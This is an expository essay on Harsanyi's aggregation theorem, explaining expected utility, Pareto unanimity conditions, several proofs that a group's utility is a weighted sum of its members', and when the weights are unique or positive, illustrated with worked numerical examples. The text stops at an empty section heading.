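# Can a group be treated as a single utility-maximising individual? Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and its limits under risk

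## What would it mean for a group to be one utility-maximising individual?

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice under risk. It describes a person who assigns a number, a utility, to every possible outcome and prefers the option with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Economists and philosophers often extend this description to groups. They write about what a household wants, how much risk a country will bear or what society prefers, as if several people with different tastes were one person with one utility function. Whether a group can be treated this way is largely a mathematical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what we mean by "as if".

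### Lotteries, axioms and utility

The theory is about rankings of lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a known probability attached to each, such as $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3. A sure thing counts as a lottery with all the probability on one outcome. Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that economists speak of "risk" when the probabilities are given, as in roulette, and of "uncertainty" when they are not, as in betting on horses. Members of a group who face risk in this sense all use the same probabilities, so they can differ only in what they want.

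John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the first axioms for this theory in 1944. In the modern form found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), there are four conditions on a person's ranking of lotteries:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes a first lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, likes the first at least as much as the third.
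- Continuity: if one lottery lies between two others in the ranking, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the person prefers.

Continuity excludes infinite values. If eternal life were infinitely good, as in Pascal's wager, even a tiny chance of it would be better than any ordinary pleasure, so no gamble on it would be exactly as good as that pleasure. To illustrate independence, suppose someone prefers a strawberry to an apple and must choose one before a coin is tossed. On heads they get the fruit they chose, and on tails they get a coconut whatever they chose. Independence requires them to choose the strawberry, because their choice matters only on heads, where they get either the strawberry or the apple. People have objected to independence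 as a rule for both individuals and groups, though it seems harmless in this example.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking which satisfies all four axioms (a vNM ranking, for short) has a utility function behind it. There is a function u on outcomes such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher, where the expected utility of a lottery with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

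p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

This condition applies only to choices. Hänni (2023) points out in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* that meeting it does not imply that the chooser works internally like a utility maximiser or even has a concept of utility. We can therefore sensibly ask the question about a group such as a committee, which may well have a ranking even though it has no mind to hold a utility function.

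Utility numbers come from comparing gambles with sure outcomes. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025), a person likes bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana gets utility 1 and a coconut gets 0. The utility of a strawberry is the chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, that would be exactly as good as a strawberry for sure. If that chance is 70%, the strawberry has utility 0.7. If the chance for an apple is 40%, the apple has utility 0.4.

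In a fair coin toss between a strawberry and an apple, independence lets the person swap each fruit for the gamble that is exactly as good. The toss then gives equal odds of a 70% or a 40% chance of a banana, which makes a 55% chance overall. So the toss has utility 0.55, the average of 0.7 and 0.4. This averaging follows from repeated substitution and the ordinary rules of probability, without a separate assumption about psychology.

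Fruit better than a banana or worse than a coconut fits on the same scale. If a banana is exactly as good as an 80% chance of grapes and a 20% chance of a coconut, grapes have utility 1/0.8, or 1.25. If a coconut is exactly as good as a 20% chance of a banana and an 80% chance of a lemon, the lemon has utility −0.25.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we set the coconut at 10 and the banana at 30 instead, the strawberry moves to 24, the apple to 18 and the coin toss to 21, and the person's preferences don't change. In general, if u represents a person's ranking, then so does a·u + b, for any positive number a and any number b. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one example. Ratios of utilities are therefore meaningless, because they change with the scale. The strawberry scored 1.75 times as much as the apple on the old scale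 and 1.33 times as much on the new one. Ratios of differences between utilities stay the same. On both scales, the step from apple to strawberry is as large as the step from strawberry to banana.

As Mongin and Pivato stress, cubing the expected utility of every lottery would also leave the ranking unchanged. Affine transformations are special only because they alone keep the averaging formula. Fitting this formula does not settle whether the numbers also measure how strongly someone wants a thing or how well off it makes them. The procedure also does not compare one person's unit of utility with another's.

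### Risk aversion

When outcomes are sums of money, the shape of u describes a person's attitude to risk. Suppose u(x) = √x and the person has an even chance of getting $1,000 or nothing. The expected utility is half of √1,000, or about 15.8, which is also the utility of $250 for sure. The gamble pays $500 on average, but the person would trade it for any sure amount above $250. The first $500 adds about 22.4 to utility and the second only about 9.3, so an even chance of gaining the second does not make up for an equal chance of losing the first. A utility function is concave if each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, and a person with a concave utility of money is risk-averse. A person whose utility function is a straight line is risk-neutral and values every gamble at its average payout.

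To compare people, economists need a measure of curvature that does not depend on the arbitrary unit of utility. Doubling u doubles both u″ and u′, so dividing one by the other cancels the unit. The result, −u″(x)/u′(x), is called absolute risk aversion. For √x it equals 1/(2x), so a person with this utility function minds a bet of fixed size less as they grow richer. To avoid a small fair bet, a person would pay roughly half its variance times their absolute risk aversion. At a wealth of $1,000, the person with utility √x has absolute risk aversion of 0.0005, and a coin toss to win or lose $100 has variance 10,000, so the formula gives $2.50. The exact figure is $2.51.

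Suppose the square-root person and a risk-neutral partner are offered a joint choice between $400 for certain and the even chance of $1,000. Choosing alone, the first would take the $400 and the second would gamble, and both are coherent. The axioms for individuals don't settle what the pair should do, or whether its choices would look like those of a third person with a utility function in between.

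### A group with no ranking at all

Voting can fail to settle such disagreements because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three colleagues must choose among restaurants x, y and z. From best to worst, the first ranks them x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. If they vote on each pair, a majority prefers x to y (the first and third), y to z (the first and second), and z to x (the second and third).

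The Marquis de Condorcet published this example in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents it as one of the founding results of its field. The majority's preferences are not transitive, even though each colleague's are. No utility function can represent the majority's preferences, because it would have to give x a higher number than y, y a higher number than z, and z a higher number than x. The group also has no best option. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, each voter could maximise by picking their own favourite, but whichever option is picked, a majority prefers another. In practice, the outcome depends on the order of voting. If the colleagues vote between x and y first, and then between the winner and z, they eat at z. If they start with y and z, they eat at x.

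The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method, majority rule included, can combine the rankings of two or more people over three or more options and satisfy five conditions that each look reasonable. But the methods Arrow considered use only rankings. Choices among lotteries provide more information, which makes it easy to construct a coherent group ranking. Suppose the colleagues' answers about odds produce the utilities below, with each person's favourite option at 1 and least favourite at 0.

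| Restaurant | First | Second | Third | Sum | Sum with the third colleague's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| y | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| z | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The plain sum ranks y first, then x, then z, which removes the cycle. Doubling the third colleague's numbers doesn't change that colleague's preferences, but it puts z first and y last. It is therefore easy to produce a coherent ranking but hard to justify choosing one over another.

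### Three readings of the question

"The group is like an individual" can mean at least three different things.

It can mean that some vNM ranking for the group respects its members' unanimous judgements. Such a ranking need only be possible, and anyone could hold it, including a parent, a planner or an outside observer. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that any such ranking maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Hänni lists cases where a collective plausibly decides on behalf of its members, among them a family, a country and the European Union. But Hänni cautions that some collectives may reasonably have preferences that they do not hold on any member's behalf, and that unanimity would be the wrong test for these. Harsanyi, by contrast, wanted moral evaluation to depend only on individuals, with no appeal to "the separate interests of a superindividual state", as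 Gustafsson and Kowalczyk recount.

In a narrower sense, a group is one individual if it chooses among risky incomes as if it had a single utility function of its total income. If two siblings who own a farm with an uncertain income and divide whatever it earns meet this condition, an outsider could predict their choices without knowing who gets what. A group ranking that respects unanimity does not guarantee this, because it covers complete outcomes and may distinguish $600 for the sister and $400 for the brother from the reverse, which a utility function of the total cannot do. Economists who study risk sharing have worked out when such a function exists.

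The claim can also be empirical, meaning that the observed choices of actual households, committees and teams resemble those of a single expected-utility maximiser. No theorem settles whether they do. A committee may have a coherent ranking available but never use it because it votes on pairs of options, and a family may choose consistently because one member makes all the decisions.

### What respecting unanimity requires

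The reading in terms of unanimous judgements needs an exact account of unanimity, and there are several on offer. They take their name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, set out the variants and the logical relations between them. In words, for any two lotteries:

| Condition | If the members… | …then the group |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | are all indifferent between the two | is indifferent |
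| Pareto preference | all find the first at least as good as the second | finds the first at least as good |
| Weak Pareto | all prefer the first | prefers the first |
| Strong Pareto | are all indifferent; or all find the first at least as good, and at least one prefers it | is indifferent in the one case and prefers the first in the other |

Authors use different names for these conditions. Mongin and Pivato call the second half of strong Pareto "strict Pareto", and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's "Ex-Ante Pareto" amounts to strong Pareto. Strong Pareto implies the other three. Pareto preference implies Pareto indifference, because if all members are indifferent between two lotteries, they find each at least as good as the other, and so must the group. Weak Pareto implies neither, because it applies only when every member strictly prefers the same lottery.

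Some odd group rankings show how much the four conditions differ in strength. Hänni mentions a group that ranks lotteries by minus the sum of its members' utilities. This group reverses every preference that all its members share, but it satisfies Pareto indifference. A group that is indifferent between all lotteries also satisfies Pareto preference, but it violates weak Pareto whenever its members agree on an improvement. A group that copies one member's ranking satisfies every condition except strong Pareto, which it violates when that member is indifferent and someone else stands to gain. Both sums in the restaurant table satisfy all four conditions.

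All these conditions apply to lotteries, that is, to prospects before the risk resolves (ex ante), which demands more of a group than applying them only to final outcomes (ex post). Suppose two people each value an apple at 0.4, on a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1. They can have an apple each, or toss a fair coin for one banana, with a coconut for the loser. The toss is worth 0.5 to each of them, so both prefer it, and weak Pareto requires the group to prefer it too. But however the coin lands, the loser would rather have had the apple. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics of Harsanyi reject the condition here, accepting that unanimity about outcomes binds the group but denying that unanimity about prospects does.

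## What does Harsanyi's theorem prove, and how?

In the restaurant table, we produced a coherent ranking for three colleagues by adding up their utilities. We could also have multiplied the utilities, or judged each option by whoever likes it least. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) showed that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group's ranking of lotteries satisfies the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference.

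The theorem has three premises about n members who rank the same set of lotteries:

- Each member's ranking satisfies the vNM axioms.
- The group's ranking satisfies them too.
- Pareto indifference holds: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Write u₁, …, uₙ for the members' utility functions and u for the social utility function, and let u(p) stand for the expected utility of a lottery p. Then there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

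u(p) = a₁u₁(p) + … + aₙuₙ(p) + b.

The numbers a₁, …, aₙ are the weights. The constant b reflects only the arbitrary zero points and never affects a comparison. The premises don't fix the size of the weights or even guarantee that they are positive. Guaranteeing positive weights requires a stronger unanimity condition.

The converse is easy to prove. If u has this form and every member is indifferent between p and q, each term of the sum is the same for both lotteries, and so is the total. Showing that no other vNM ranking satisfies Pareto indifference is harder.

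Hänni notes that for a group of one, the theorem gives the familiar result that two utility functions for the same ranking differ only in zero point and unit.

### An example with four outcomes

Suppose two friends have applied for concert tickets, and neither minds whether the other goes. Each has utility 1 with a ticket and 0 without one. Suppose the group's utility is 0 if neither goes, 3 if only the first goes, and 2 if only the second goes.

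| Outcome | First friend | Second friend | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| w: neither goes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x: only the first goes | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| y: only the second goes | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| z: both go | 1 | 1 | ? |

Now compare two lotteries. In one, a fair coin decides between x and y, so exactly one friend goes. In the other, the coin decides between w and z, so they both go or both stay at home. Either way, each friend has an even chance of a ticket and an expected utility of 0.5. Both are indifferent, so the group must be indifferent too. Because the group also maximises expected utility, this means that

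½u(x) + ½u(y) = ½u(w) + ½u(z),

and therefore

u(z) = u(x) + u(y) − u(w).

Given the numbers in the table, the group must give z a value of 5. Suppose it gave z 6 instead, perhaps because it liked the friends to go together. It would then value the lottery between w and z at 3 and the lottery between x and y at 2.5, so it would prefer the first lottery although neither friend does. If it gave z only 4, it would prefer the second, although again neither friend does.

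To find the weights, let a₁ be u(x) − u(w), the group's gain when the first friend gets a ticket, and let a₂ be u(y) − u(w). Let b be u(w). In the example these are 3, 2 and 0. The formula holds at w, x and y by construction, and at z because of the equation above. It then holds for every lottery over the four outcomes, because expected utilities are averages.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the theorem using lotteries like these, one in which the members' fortunes are correlated and one in which they are anti-correlated. Unanimity requires the group to value a chance that both members gain at once the same as a gamble in which only one of them gains. Since the group can value each member's gain separately, the value of the joint gain must be the sum of those values.

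The method also works for utilities between 0 and 1. Suppose a fifth outcome, t, gives both friends a place with a poor view, which is worth 0.4 to the first and 0.7 to the second. Compare an even chance of t or w with a lottery that gives x a probability of 0.2, y a probability of 0.35 and w the remaining 0.45. Under both lotteries the first friend has an expected utility of 0.2 and the second 0.35, so the group is indifferent. The group values the second lottery at 0.2 × 3 + 0.35 × 2, or 1.3. It must therefore value t at 2.6, which is 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.7. (Mixing t with w keeps the probabilities of x and y from adding up to more than 1.)

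### Why three outcomes are too few

Now suppose there is only one ticket, so z cannot happen. The first friend's expected utility is then the probability of x, and the second's is the probability of y. If both friends are indifferent between two lotteries, the lotteries give the same probability to x, the same to y, and hence the same to w, so they are the same lottery. Pareto indifference therefore requires only that the group be indifferent between a lottery and itself.

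The group can value w, x and y at 0, 3 and 2, or at 0, −1 and 50, without violating the condition. Both are weighted sums, with weights 3 and 2 in the first case and −1 and 50 in the second. Any other assignment of numbers is also a weighted sum, so the theorem is true here but doesn't restrict the group's values.

We can picture each outcome as a point on graph paper, with one friend's utility along each axis and the group's utility as a height above the paper. By the theorem, all the heights lie on one flat surface. Any three heights fix such a surface, as long as the points below them are not in a line, and a fourth height then has to lie on it. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states the general fact that a vNM utility function can take any values on a collection of points if none of them is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed.

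Counting dimensions shows when the theorem rules out some group rankings. With n members, it always does so if there are at least n + 2 outcomes. With n + 1 outcomes or fewer, it does so only if the members' utilities overlap, as they do when two members want exactly the same things. Most applications have far more outcomes than members, since every possible division of a sum of money is a separate outcome.

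### The general proof

The example relied on outcomes that change one friend's utility and leave the other's alone. A real group may not have any. Two parents who care only about their child's health always gain or lose together. The proof by De Meyer and Mongin does without such outcomes. For each lottery p, it uses the list

F(p) = (u(p), u₁(p), …, uₙ(p)),

with the group's expected utility first and the members' after it.

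These lists have a convex range, which means that any weighted average of two attainable lists is also attainable. Suppose a biased coin picks lottery p with probability λ and lottery q otherwise. Each member's expected utility is then λ times their utility for p plus (1 − λ) times their utility for q. The same is true of the group, because we assumed that it also maximises expected utility. So the biased coin yields the list λF(p) + (1 − λ)F(q). This step needs lotteries because, if the friends could choose only among w, x, y and z, no two options would leave them both indifferent, and the group could give z any value.

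For every pair of lotteries p and q, the difference F(p) − F(q) records what the group and each member gain from a change from q to p. The set D of all these differences is convex, like the set of lists F(p), and symmetric, because reversing a change flips every sign. Pareto indifference means that D contains no list (−c, 0, …, 0) with c greater than zero, where every member is indifferent and the group loses. These forbidden lists form a ray, a half-line that runs from the origin along the group's axis. By symmetry, D also contains no list where the group alone gains.

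The ray also misses a larger set, V, which contains everything we can make by multiplying differences in D by any numbers and adding the results. Suppose V contained a forbidden list. Wherever a multiplier in that sum is negative, we can make it positive by reversing the corresponding change. Dividing the sum by the total of the multipliers then gives a weighted average of differences in D, which lies in D by convexity. But dividing a forbidden list by a positive number only moves it along the ray, so D would contain a forbidden list, contrary to Pareto indifference.

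V is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. We now have two convex sets with no point in common, and separating hyperplane theorems say that a flat surface can be put between such sets. The ray comes arbitrarily close to V at the origin, so De Meyer and Mongin first slide it one unit outwards, which leaves the lists (−c, 0, …, 0) with c at least 1. Finitely many linear inequalities describe each of the two sets, and for sets of this kind a strict version of the theorem holds. It supplies numbers v₀, v₁, …, vₙ such that the expression

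v₀z₀ + v₁z₁ + … + vₙzₙ

is larger for every list z on the shifted ray than for any list in V.

On V itself, the expression must always be zero. If it had some other value for a list in V, then a large positive or negative multiple of that list, which also lies in V, would push the expression above its value on the ray. The expression is therefore positive on the shifted ray. At (−1, 0, …, 0) it equals −v₀, so v₀ is negative. Since V contains every difference F(p) − F(q), we have

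v₀[u(p) − u(q)] + v₁[u₁(p) − u₁(q)] + … + vₙ[uₙ(p) − uₙ(q)] = 0.

Dividing by −v₀ and rearranging gives

u(p) − u(q) = a₁[u₁(p) − u₁(q)] + … + aₙ[uₙ(p) − uₙ(q)],

where each weight aᵢ is −vᵢ/v₀. If we hold q fixed and gather everything that depends on it into a constant b, we get the formula in the theorem.

In the concert example, the differences from w are (3, 1, 0) for x, (2, 0, 1) for y and (5, 1, 1) for z. All three lie in one plane, and the numbers −1, 3 and 2 make the expression zero for each of them, so the weights are 3 and 2. If the group had put z at 6, its difference would be (6, 1, 1). Subtracting the differences for x and y would leave (1, 0, 0), a gain for the group alone. V would then fill the whole three-dimensional space, including the ray, so no separating plane would exist.

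The argument requires a finite number of members but allows any number of outcomes. (Mongin and Pivato mention a 1997 proof by Zhou that covers infinitely many members.) The argument also does not require the numbers to be utilities. De Meyer and Mongin point out that the same result applies to certain kinds of probabilities, because these too have a convex range.

### Two shorter proofs

Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, give a proof that is easier to remember. They begin by restating Pareto indifference, which holds exactly when the group's utility depends only on the list of members' utilities, because everyone is indifferent between two lotteries with the same list. The group's utility can therefore be written as u = G(u₁, …, uₙ) for some function G.

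When two lotteries are mixed in equal parts, each member's utility is halfway between its values for the two lotteries, and so is the group's. The same holds for any other proportions. So G changes at a constant rate along the straight line between any two attainable lists of members' utilities. A function that does this everywhere on a convex set has a flat graph, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

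Hänni's proof applies to finitely many outcomes. When a group's utility is not a weighted sum of its members' utilities, the proof finds lotteries for which the group's preferences violate the Pareto condition. It represents each utility function as a row of numbers, one for each outcome, and isolates the part of the group's row that no combination of the members' rows and a constant row can reproduce. This leftover is at right angles to all those rows, so multiplying it entry by entry with any of them and adding the results gives zero.

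If the group puts z at 6, its row for w, x, y and z is (0, 3, 2, 6), and the leftover is (0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25). Adding this to the lottery that gives each outcome a probability of 0.25 produces an even chance of w or z. Neither friend's expected utility has changed, but the group's has risen from 2.75 to 3, which violates Pareto indifference. Subtracting the leftover instead produces an even chance of x or y. The example began with these two lotteries. In the general proof, we add only a small multiple of the leftover, so that no probability becomes negative. Any nonzero leftover would violate Pareto indifference in the same way, so the leftover must be zero.

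### When are the weights unique?

Rescaling a utility function changes the weights harmlessly. Doubling the social utility function doubles all the weights, and doubling one member's utility function halves that member's weight. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato summarises results from a 1991 survey by the economist John Weymark, including a condition that excludes any other change. This condition, called independent prospects, requires that for every member there are two lotteries such that the member prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent.

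The condition is enough because, if only member i has a preference between p and q, the other members' terms cancel and the group's gain u(p) − u(q) equals aᵢ times the member's gain uᵢ(p) − uᵢ(q). The weight aᵢ is therefore the group's gain divided by the member's gain. In the concert example, only the first friend has a preference between x and w, and only the second has one between y and w.

In *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*, Fishburn (1984) proved that the weights are unique only if the condition holds. Coulhon and Mongin explain why by applying Harsanyi's theorem to the members themselves. Suppose the condition fails for member j, so that j is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the others are. This is Pareto indifference with j in the role of the group, so j's utility must be a weighted sum of the others' utilities plus a constant. We can therefore shift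 weight between j and the others without changing the group's ranking.

The simplest case is a pair of twins with identical utility functions. Weights of 5 and 0 give the same group ranking as 2 and 3, or 10 and −5. The problem can also be well hidden. The three colleagues who were choosing a restaurant had different utilities, and no two of them ranked the restaurants in the same order:

| Restaurant | First | Second | Third | Sum with weights 1, 1, 1 | Sum with weights 1.65, 1.60, 1.94 |
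|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.62 |
| y | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.92 |
| z | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.42 |

The last two columns differ by 1.12 in every row, so they rank all lotteries over the restaurants the same way. An observer who knew everything about the group's preferences could not tell whether it weights the colleagues' utilities equally or gives the third colleague's the most weight. With only three restaurants, there is no pair of lotteries between which one colleague has a preference and the other two are indifferent. Adding a fourth restaurant to which all three assign utility 0 would make the weights unique.

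Coulhon and Mongin consider a partial remedy, which is to pick a largest possible subset of members whose utilities do not overlap and give everyone else a weight of zero. The remaining members then have unique weights, but there are usually several such subsets. With the twins, we would have to give one all the weight and the other none. Coulhon and Mongin describe as "slippery" the reply that this choice does not matter because the twins have the same preferences, since that reply relies on a principle of equal treatment that the theorem does not contain.

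### The gap in Harsanyi's proof

Harsanyi's own proof was closer to the concert example than to the general argument. It relied on a lemma that if everyone's utility for one lottery is the same multiple of their utility for another, then the group's utility for the first is also that multiple of its utility for the second. Harsanyi then split each list of utilities into parts that each affect only one member. This step assumes, though Harsanyi did not say so, that one member's utility can vary while everyone else's stays the same. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, identify this assumption as independent prospects, the condition that makes the weights unique.

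Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit the philosopher Michael Resnik with first pointing out the gap, in 1983. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin, Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in 1981 had already shown that the theorem does not need the assumption. Fishburn gave another general proof in 1984, by a long induction. Border (1985), in *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem*, gave a more direct proof with a separating hyperplane, the tool that De Meyer and Mongin later used for their more general result. Harsanyi repeated essentially his original argument in a 1977 book and made the assumption explicit only in 1992.

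Coulhon and Mongin found another slip in the 1977 version. Harsanyi applied the lemma to negative multiples as well as positive ones, but the negative of an attainable list of utilities may not be attainable. In the concert example, (1, 1) is attainable but (−1, −1) is not. They fix this by moving the zero point to the interior of the set of attainable lists, which leaves room to move a little in every direction. They also conclude that simple facts about convex sets can replace what looked like special assumptions in Harsanyi's proof.

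How much the gap matters depends on what the theorem is used for. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk keep Harsanyi's assumption, arguing that ethical theory may consider any logically possible situation, including those in which only one person's fortunes change. This defence is reasonable if the theorem is about moral evaluation in general, but it helps less with an actual household or committee, whose options may never separate its members' interests. For such groups we need the general proof, and we must accept that there may be no fact about how much weight each member gets.

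### The group's ranking is a premise

The theorem assumes that the group already has a vNM ranking and does not explain how it might come to have one. Mongin and Pivato, like Hänni, list the group's rationality as a separate assumption from the members' rationality. The theorem does not apply to the colleagues who voted on pairs of restaurants, because their majority preferences formed a cycle and so violated this assumption.

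Suppose we drop this premise and keep the others. The two friends' group could then rank each lottery by the lower of their two expected utilities. This ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. It also satisfies Pareto indifference, because if both friends are indifferent between two lotteries, both lotteries have the same lower number. But it puts x and y at 0 each and a fair coin toss between them at 0.5. Independence requires a mixture of two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as either, so the ranking violates it. No weighted sum of the friends' utilities can reproduce this ranking. It puts w, x and y all at 0, so both weights would have to be zero, but it also ranks z above w, which is impossible if both weights are zero.

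So Pareto indifference alone gives only the first half of Coulhon and Mongin's proof, that the group's ranking depends only on the members' expected utilities. The weighted sum comes from the group's independence axiom. d'Aspremont and Mongin show that, for a ranking of lists of utilities, independence is equivalent to requiring that the ranking stay the same if we multiply all members' utilities by one positive number and add a constant to each member's, which may differ from member to member. Weighted sums meet this requirement because the constants cancel in any comparison. Ranking outcomes by the lower utility violates it. If we add 1 to the first friend's utility in every outcome, x becomes (2, 0) and y becomes (1, 1), so the two outcomes are no longer tied. Anyone who accepts Pareto indifference but rejects weighted sums must therefore reject one of the vNM axioms for the group, and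 critics have mostly chosen independence.

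## What does Pareto indifference do, and what do other unanimity conditions add?

Pareto indifference stops a group from caring about anything that none of its members cares about. Suppose the two friends could get their concert tickets through a fair draw or by bribing the organiser, with the same chances either way. If neither friend minds how the tickets arrive, the group must be indifferent between the draw and the bribe, whatever outsiders think of bribery. If one does mind, that friend's utility already reflects the objection. d'Aspremont and Mongin use "welfarism" to mean that the group's ranking depends only on its members' utilities. Some critics reject the condition because they want the group to value equality for its own sake.

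Pareto indifference allows a group to count a member's utility negatively or not at all. Suppose the group gives the first friend a weight of 3 and the second a weight of −2. It then values the outcome at 3 if only the first goes and at 1 if both go, so it prefers to send the first friend alone, although this makes the second worse off and the first no better off. The group still satisfies Pareto indifference, because any weighted sum of the members' utilities does. So does a group with weights of 3 and 0, which ignores the second friend.

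Harsanyi wanted the theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's welfare. D'Aspremont and Mongin see the signs of the weights on people's utilities as the first obstacle to this reading. Some weights could be zero or negative, so that a person's welfare would not count or would count against an option.

### From any weights to positive weights

Pareto preference requires the group to find one lottery at least as good as another whenever all its members do. Both friends find it at least as good for both to go as for only the first to go. The group must agree, so the second friend's weight cannot be negative. Swapping the friends shows that the first friend's weight cannot be negative either.

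De Meyer and Mongin adapt their separation proof to groups whose options never separate the members' interests. Pareto indifference forbids changes in which the group loses and every member neither gains nor loses. Pareto preference also forbids changes in which the group loses, some members gain and none loses. The separating expression must be positive for all these forbidden changes, including those that benefit one member by an arbitrarily large amount. If that member's weight were negative, a large enough gain would make the expression negative, so no member can have a negative weight.

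The result shows only that some non-negative weights represent the group's ranking, and other weights may represent the same ranking. For example, giving the twins weights of 10 and −5 is equivalent to giving them 5 and 0, so the group satisfies Pareto preference despite the negative weight. The sign of one member's weight has a definite meaning only if the weights are unique.

Pareto preference still allows the group to ignore someone. With weights of 3 and 0, the friends' group is indifferent between sending the first friend alone and sending both. Strong Pareto rules this out because sending both benefits the second friend and harms nobody. De Meyer and Mongin restate strong Pareto as a single condition. If every member finds p at least as good as q, but the group finds q at least as good as p, then the group and all its members must be indifferent. They prove that this condition holds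 exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum with positive weights.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) uses this result as the last step in an argument for equal weights. Other conditions make the weights equal, and strong Pareto then makes the common weight positive, so we can set it to 1. Without such conditions, one person's weight may be positive but tiny. A group with weights of 1,000 and 0.001 satisfies strong Pareto, although the second friend's interests would almost never change its choice.

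### Why weak Pareto needs some agreement

Weak Pareto constrains the group only when every member strictly prefers the same lottery. This may make it seem the hardest condition to reject, but it also means the condition may never apply. De Meyer and Mongin give two counterexamples that rely on this.

In one example, the options are pairs of numbers (x, y). The two members have utilities y and −y, and the group has utility x. The members could be neighbours who disagree about where to put a fence, with y as its position and x as its height. Every metre that one gains, the other loses, and neither cares about the height. They never both prefer one lottery to another, so weak Pareto never applies, and the group can rank fences by height alone. No weighted sum of y and −y equals x, so Harsanyi's conclusion fails. The second half of strong Pareto doesn't apply either, because neither neighbour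 can gain without the other losing. The group violates only Pareto indifference, because it prefers a higher fence in the same place when both neighbours are indifferent.

In the other counterexample, the options are single numbers x, the members have utilities −x and 0, and the group has utility x. For example, in a household, one person might want the thermostat as low as possible and the other might not care, while the group prefers higher settings. Weak Pareto holds trivially, because the second person is always indifferent. Pareto indifference also holds, because if the first person is indifferent between two lotteries, the lotteries have the same average setting, so the group is indifferent too. This time the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but only if the first person's weight is −1. Strong Pareto would exclude this ranking, because turning the thermostat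 down benefits one person and harms nobody.

Neither group has what De Meyer and Mongin call minimum agreement, which requires at least one pair of lotteries where every member prefers the same one. If a group does have minimum agreement, weak Pareto gives non-negative weights, at least one of them positive.

To see why, start from what separation gives us under weak Pareto alone, which is an equation of the form

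k·u(p) = c₁u₁(p) + … + cₙuₙ(p) + c.

The equation holds for every lottery p. None of the numbers k, c₁, …, cₙ is negative, and at least one of c₁, …, cₙ is positive. If k is positive, dividing by it shows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. But k may be zero, and then the equation doesn't restrict the group's utility. For the neighbours, it reduces to 0 = y − y. Suppose, however, that every member prefers r to s. Their gains from moving from s to r, multiplied by c₁, …, cₙ, add up to a positive number. This number equals k times the group's gain, so k cannot be zero.

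The concert example shows how even a little agreement among the members forces the group to respect their indifference. The group values both friends going at 6, a coin toss that sends exactly one friend at 2.5, and a coin toss that sends both or neither at 3. This violates Pareto indifference but does not by itself violate weak Pareto.

We can now add a 5% chance that something overrides the coin. The override sends both friends under the first coin and neither under the second. Each friend then has a 52.5% chance of going under the first coin and a 47.5% chance under the second, so both prefer the first. The group values the first at 2.675 and the second at 2.85, so it prefers the second, which violates weak Pareto. The same construction works for any group with minimal agreement, provided the override is improbable enough.

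Minimal agreement is usually a mild assumption. Suppose two people must divide $100 and each cares only about their own share. If both are risk-neutral, their expected shares always add up to $100, so they never both prefer one lottery to another. If both are risk-averse, with the utility function √x, an equal split gives each of them a utility of about 7.1, and a coin toss for the whole sum gives each an expected utility of 5. Both prefer the split, so minimal agreement holds even though every dollar for one is a dollar less for the other.

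De Meyer and Mongin report that John Weymark had reached the same results for weak and strong Pareto in 1993, for lotteries over finitely many outcomes. Weymark (1995), in *Further remarks on Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem and the weak Pareto principle*, extended the results on weak Pareto to more general sets of options. All the results in this table assume vNM rankings for the members and the group:

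| Unanimity condition | What follows for the group's utility |
|---|---|
| Weak Pareto alone | It may not be a weighted sum at all |
| Pareto indifference | Weighted sum, with weights of any sign |
| Weak Pareto and minimal agreement | Weighted sum, with no negative weights and at least one positive |
| Pareto preference | Weighted sum, with no negative weights |
| Strong Pareto | Weighted sum, with all weights positive |

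Mongin proves that the same pattern holds for Pareto indifference, Pareto preference and strong Pareto when a rule must use the same weights whatever utility functions the members have.

### When unanimity holds only nearly

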